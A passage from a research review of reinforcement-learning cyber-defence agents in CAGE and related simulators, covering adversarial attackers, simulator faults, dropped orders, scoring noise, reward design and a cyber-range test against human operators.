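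The PPO attacker had over three times as many simulator steps as Trident but increased losses by only 36% on average. Against HMARL4, it did much less damage than the stock attacker. If the attacker's payoff is the defender's loss, that gives HMARL4 an exploitability of −626 relative to the stock attacker. By Miles's criterion, the PPO attacker failed to find a better response, yet Trident found one that gained 1,301 points. A negative exploitability is therefore weak evidence that a defender is hard to exploit. The BAE Systems team may well have trained their attackers better, and CAGE 2 is a smaller game. PPO also did better in CyberWheel, another simulator, where it reduced the defender's reward slightly more than Trident did. Still, I would want to see a different kind of search fail before treating the CAGE 2 defender as hard to exploit.

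### A hand-written attacker does similar damage

Masukawa and colleagues attribute the losses to blind spots that the defenders developed by training only against scripted attackers. The losses may also occur because the stock attacker is inefficient and a more efficient one would do more damage to almost any defender.

Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker by hand, using no search and no language model. It has the same actions as the stock attacker but different priorities:

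- It attempts an exploit or an escalation to root sooner. For example, once it has user access on a host in a subnet it hasn't scanned, it tries to escalate 90% of the time instead of 50%.
- Once it has root access there, it spends 5% of its actions on further scanning instead of 50%. Nearly all the rest go on disrupting or degrading services, which directly hurts the defender's score.
- It keeps returning to hosts it already controls. They get 64% of the weight when it chooses its next host, whereas the stock attacker chooses at random.

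KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, so both lost about six times as much as before. Trident lowered H-MARL Expert's score to almost the same level, −849.85. Most of the damage to that defender therefore did not require a trained planner, although Trident did considerably more damage to its retrained copy of KEEP.

Most of the drop in KEEP's score came from the third change. With only the first two changes, it scored −316.62. Putting 16% of the weight on hosts already under root control lowered the score to −539.17, and 32% lowered it to −773.08. KEEP had trained against an attacker that often left a host after taking it, and it did badly against one that stayed to cause damage.

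Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other hand-written attackers from Trident's collection, most of which concentrate on one part of the network. KEEP scored better against seven of the eight than against the stock attacker.

### How much of the loss was avoidable?

A worse score can mean that the policy is brittle or that the game is harder. To tell these apart, we need to know how well a good defender could do against the same attacker. For reference, Rice and colleagues provide a simple rule-based defender with access to the true state of the network. It restores any compromised host it is responsible for, at most once every 30 steps per host, and scored −274.88 against Wrecker.

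| Defender | Loss to Wrecker | Loss beyond the reference | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 1,115.65 | 840.77 | 75% |
| H-MARL Expert | 842.76 | 567.88 | 67% |

So a defender with perfect information could have avoided at least three quarters of KEEP's loss and two thirds of H-MARL Expert's. A better one might have avoided more, since the rule never uses Remove and never blocks traffic. Wrecker therefore doesn't make large losses inevitable. Masukawa and colleagues report no such reference for Trident, so the same calculation can't be done for it.

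But KEEP and H-MARL Expert don't have perfect information, and the alerts they get are poor. In one set of Rice and colleagues' runs against Wrecker, only 27.9% of the hosts flagged by past alerts were compromised at a given step, compared with 20.1% of all the hosts the agents were defending. About half of the compromised hosts weren't flagged.

In two further runs, a supervising rule could override KEEP with up to 77 Restores per episode. KEEP's score improved by 241 points when the rule used the true state, but by only 35 points when it used just the flagged hosts, which is about the size of the sampling error in one 100-episode average. The simulator discarded many of the Restores in both runs because the agents were busy, so neither run shows the best that such a rule could do. I still think a defender relying on alerts could probably avoid much less than three quarters of KEEP's loss.

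The defenders in these headline comparisons were also frozen, so they could not learn when the attacker changed. An operator who noticed a new kind of attack would try to retrain the defender. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs, with average gains of 25.5, 72.4 and 109.3 points. The best run recovered only 13% of the 841 points separating KEEP from the fully informed rule. This could reflect the limits of the alerts, the limits of KEEP's design or too little retraining. Training a new defender against Wrecker from the start would help to distinguish these explanations, but Rice and colleagues trained their new copies of KEEP only against the stock attacker.

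## What a score measures and how far it carries to real networks, 2024–2026

When a defender loses six times as many points to a new attacker, its defense has almost certainly become worse. Smaller differences in score are harder to interpret, because some of the points come from simulator faults, bookkeeping and luck.

### Faults that an agent can learn

In *CybORG++* (2024), Emerson, Bates and colleagues reported three kinds of fault in the CAGE 2 version of CybORG. First, some actions work incorrectly. For example, the simulator labels one type of decoy as another, and nothing can remove the Femitter decoy, a fake file-transfer service, from a host. Second, only certain exploits reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised host. Third, the defender's observations on some hosts miss attacks much more often than they should.

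A reinforcement-learning agent learns whatever scores well in the simulator, even if it depends on the simulator's faults. Femitter is the only decoy available on two of the three enterprise servers. A Restore should remove a server's decoys along with the attacker, but if the Femitter decoy survives, an agent can learn to plant it once and never again. On a real network, the first Restore would remove the decoy and the agent would leave the server without one. The penalty fault could lead to a worse habit, since an agent has little reason to evict an attacker whose exploit never triggered a penalty.

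Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced agents' strategies, but they did not compare trained agents with and without the bugs. They tested MiniCAGE, their faster rewrite of CAGE 2, on six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders, and the average scores closely matched the original's. This is weak reassurance about trained agents, because scripted agents cannot learn to exploit a bug.

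### Dropped orders in CAGE 4

Every CAGE 2 action finishes in one step, but in CAGE 4 Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, and Analyse and planting a decoy take two. A CAGE 4 agent can therefore send an order while its previous action is still running, a problem that could not arise in CAGE 2. According to the documentation, agents should wait for each action to finish. Rice and colleagues found that if an agent doesn't wait, the simulator discards the new order without an error, which the maintainers describe as intended. The simulator still deducts a point if the discarded order was a Restore. The observation described in the documentation does not show whether an agent is busy, so an agent that relies on it has to keep track of its own actions.

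Suppose an agent orders a Restore on server A at step 10. The Restore runs through step 14, and what happens next depends on the agent:

- If it waits, it loses 1 point for the Restore and can act again at step 15.
- If it repeats the order at steps 11 to 14 because it still sees an alert, it loses 5 points. Server A recovers no sooner.
- If it orders a Restore on server B at step 12, it loses 2 points and nothing happens to server B. An agent that assumes the order worked will leave the attacker there.

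The official record lists each discarded action as a Sleep, so a reader would think the agent had chosen to do nothing.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid these losses because their developers added code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched off this check without retraining either defender:

| Defender | Score with check | Score without check | Extra loss | Discarded Restores per episode |
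|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes, so its defense of the network did not change, but its losses more than doubled. KEEP's actions changed because removing the check altered its sequence of random choices, but the penalty for extra Restores accounts for its whole loss. Without the checks, the gap between the two defenders shrank from 50.89 points to 4.49.

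The Restore charge matters even when no orders are lost. KEEP sends about 77 Restores per episode, which make up 41% of its loss, while H-MARL Expert sends about 37, which make up 27%. This difference accounts for 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL Expert leads. A comment in the code describes the charge as a penalty for the host's downtime, which is a real harm, but the score doesn't show whether H-MARL Expert needed fewer Restores because it stopped attacks earlier.

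Agents without the check are more exposed. Rice and colleagues point to a language-model defender built by Castro and colleagues, who left Sleep out of its instructions to keep it active. The defender could see that an action was still in progress, but in 101 of its 499 recorded decisions in one episode, it noted that a decoy was still being set up and ordered an Analyse anyway. The simulator discards any such order that arrives while the agent is busy.

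Dropped orders can also mislead researchers about an agent's design. Rice and colleagues tested a supervising rule that used the true list of compromised hosts to order Restores on them. Against Wrecker, the rule recovered 49% of the extra loss for KEEP but only 14% for H-MARL Expert. They first took this to mean that the hierarchical defender was harder to correct, but about 40% of the rule's orders to KEEP and 64% of those to H-MARL Expert had never run. Once the rule issued orders only to free agents, it recovered 67% for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert.

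### How much of a score is luck

KEEP draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the environment but not for the policy's choices, so the same defender can get different scores on the same 100 episodes. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same episodes to separate the two sources of variation. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between runs of the same episode and 21.03 points between episodes. The share of the variance due to KEEP's own choices is therefore

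$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} = 88.9\%$$

Differences in network difficulty account for only about a ninth of the variance. A few erratic episodes strongly affect this estimate, and without the five most variable episodes, the share due to KEEP's choices falls to 72%.

For a 100-episode average, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{59.39^2 + 21.03^2}{100}} = 6.3 \text{ points}$$

The 95% intervals from repeated evaluations were −202.61 to −180.07 for KEEP and −140.61 to −122.08 for H-MARL Expert, each about 20 points wide. Two other entries took first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard, 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, each entry would need about 1,400 episodes for that gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

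The larger differences are well outside this noise. KEEP and H-MARL Expert are 51 points apart, and KEEP lost more than 900 extra points to Wrecker, where the standard error is about 32 points.

How the agent chooses actions matters more. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. Published scores are hard to compare unless the researchers say which method they used. Rice and colleagues examined five published comparisons and found that none fully identified the software, sampling, scoring rule and attacker. HC-MARL, one of the defenders compared, reportedly used about 230 Restores per episode but lost only 146.2 points in total. Either its score leaves out the Restore penalty or it restored far fewer hosts in the runs that produced the score.

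Training adds even more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired KEEP's training code and trained three new copies from scratch, which differed only in their random seeds. The copies scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, compared with −191.34 for the released version. The first and third were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how fast each one learned. But the 127-point spread is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so comparing one trained copy of each is weak evidence of which design is better.

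The new copies trained on a fresh network layout at each update, while the released code trains on only one. For one seed, Rice and colleagues also trained a copy on a single layout. It was ahead at all four earlier checkpoints but finished 70 points behind. Training on varied layouts may therefore help in the long run, but one seed is weak evidence when results differ this much between seeds.

### What the reward leaves out

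Even a repeatable score measures only what the reward counts. In CAGE 2, if the attacker takes over a host and the defender cleans it within the same step, neither the reward nor the observation shows the intrusion. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) instead recorded the largest number of hosts compromised at any point in each step. This gave them a common measure for comparing agents trained on different rewards.

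Researchers trained 25 PPO agents against the B-line attacker in MiniCAGE for each of four reward functions. One was the default CAGE 2 reward, and the simplest alternative gave one point for each step in which no host was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet.

| Measure | Default reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts, average | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Compromised hosts, worst 5% of episodes | 2.02 | 3.11 |
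| Escalations to privileged access on enterprise hosts, per episode | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Agents trained with the simple reward kept the attacker away from the enterprise hosts much more successfully than agents trained with the default reward. They also used Restore less, even though the simple reward doesn't penalize it. Bates and colleagues recommend such rewards by default and describe the resulting policies as less risky. Their results in Yawning Titan fit that description, but in MiniCAGE the simple-reward agents' worst episodes were worse, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. A factory owner who depends on that server might reasonably prefer agents trained with the default reward.

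The order of moves within a step also matters. In Yawning Titan, agents trained on a complex reward allowed an average of 5.65 compromised hosts when the attacker always moved first. When the order was random during both training and testing, the average rose to 13.24. For agents trained on the best simple reward, it rose from 0.90 to 4.50. A fixed order makes the defender's job artificially easy, because under random order the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row, as a real one could.

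### Two parts of the sim-to-real gap

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists and divides the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualization gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modeling gap arises when researchers turn the defense problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. An unremovable decoy is an example of the virtualization gap, and CAGE 4's handling of busy agents is an example of the modeling gap.

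An agent trained on a perfect copy of a company's network would still be a poor defender if its observations in training told it which hosts were compromised, because no monitoring tool can reliably provide that information.

An emulator lets researchers check for both problems before deployment. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) describes CybORG as supporting both simulation and emulation but uses only the simulator. CybORG's emulator was closed to outsiders, and CyberWheel's developers gave the lack of an emulation environment as one reason for not building on the CAGE 2 version.

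*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes deploying a CAGE 2 defender in a realistic environment, but that environment is the CybORG simulator. The competition scores and the later tests on altered networks and against new attackers also come from simulation, so they cannot show how much performance a CAGE agent would lose on real machines.

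A British defense program had some success moving an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that the move took substantial engineering work.

### A test on 37 virtual machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test. Its agents learned in the Meta Attack Language (MAL) Simulator, which has its own attackers and rewards, rather than in CAGE. Like KEEP, they are inductive graph agents.

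The test network had 37 virtual machines running Windows or Linux, and simulated employees sent email and opened files. An automated attacker called Lore had two hours to break in. Every 30 seconds the defender checked for new alerts and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other subnets. At every step, the defender received a penalty for each compromised machine and for each machine it had shut down or blocked.

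Nyberg and colleagues trained one agent on clean alerts and another with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. They compared both with a simple heuristic that reacts to every alert, with a defender that does nothing, and with five people experienced in log analysis. Lore either explored widely or followed a guided route to the payroll server. The average scores with simulated employees present were:

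| Defender | Exploring attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | −2,875 | −2,956 |
| Agent trained on noisy alerts | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| No action | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Heuristic | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Agent trained on clean alerts | −14,270 | −13,205 |

Only the agent trained on noisy alerts beat the heuristic. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and roughly matched the human operators. Only two people faced the exploring attacker and only three faced the guided one, but they beat the automated defenders by a large margin.

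The noise-trained agent's main weakness was overreaction. Against the guided attacker, its intrusion costs were lower than the human operators' (1,655 versus 2,141), but its shutdowns and blocks cost 4,157, compared with 815 for theirs. The agent would have matched doing nothing only if intrusions had cost about 3.4 times as much.

False alerts explain much of this. With simulated employees present, each type of attack alert had an average 3.3% chance of appearing falsely at any step, more than three times the rate in the noisy training. Against the guided attacker, adding the employees increased losses by 80% for the noise-trained agent and 109% for the clean-trained agent. Even a little noise in training helped a lot, since the noise-trained agent lost less than half as much as the clean-trained one in this setting.

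The agents coped better with changes to the network. Nyberg and colleagues removed a random subset of three machines before each episode, which did not significantly affect any defender's score. This was a mild test, because none of the three machines was on the guided attacker's route and no episode added a machine.

Some problems appeared only on the virtual machines. The attacker's first machine lacked monitoring software by mistake, so the defenders could not see or clean it, although in training they could shut the attacker out completely. In early trials, the defenders seemed to be blocking Lore, but a comparison with doing nothing showed that Lore was malfunctioning. Shutdown and blocking orders sometimes failed because the monitoring system's queue was full, but the defenders assumed that every order had worked. An agent for a real network would need to check that its orders took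 effect, even if CAGE 4's maintainers changed how the simulator treats busy agents.
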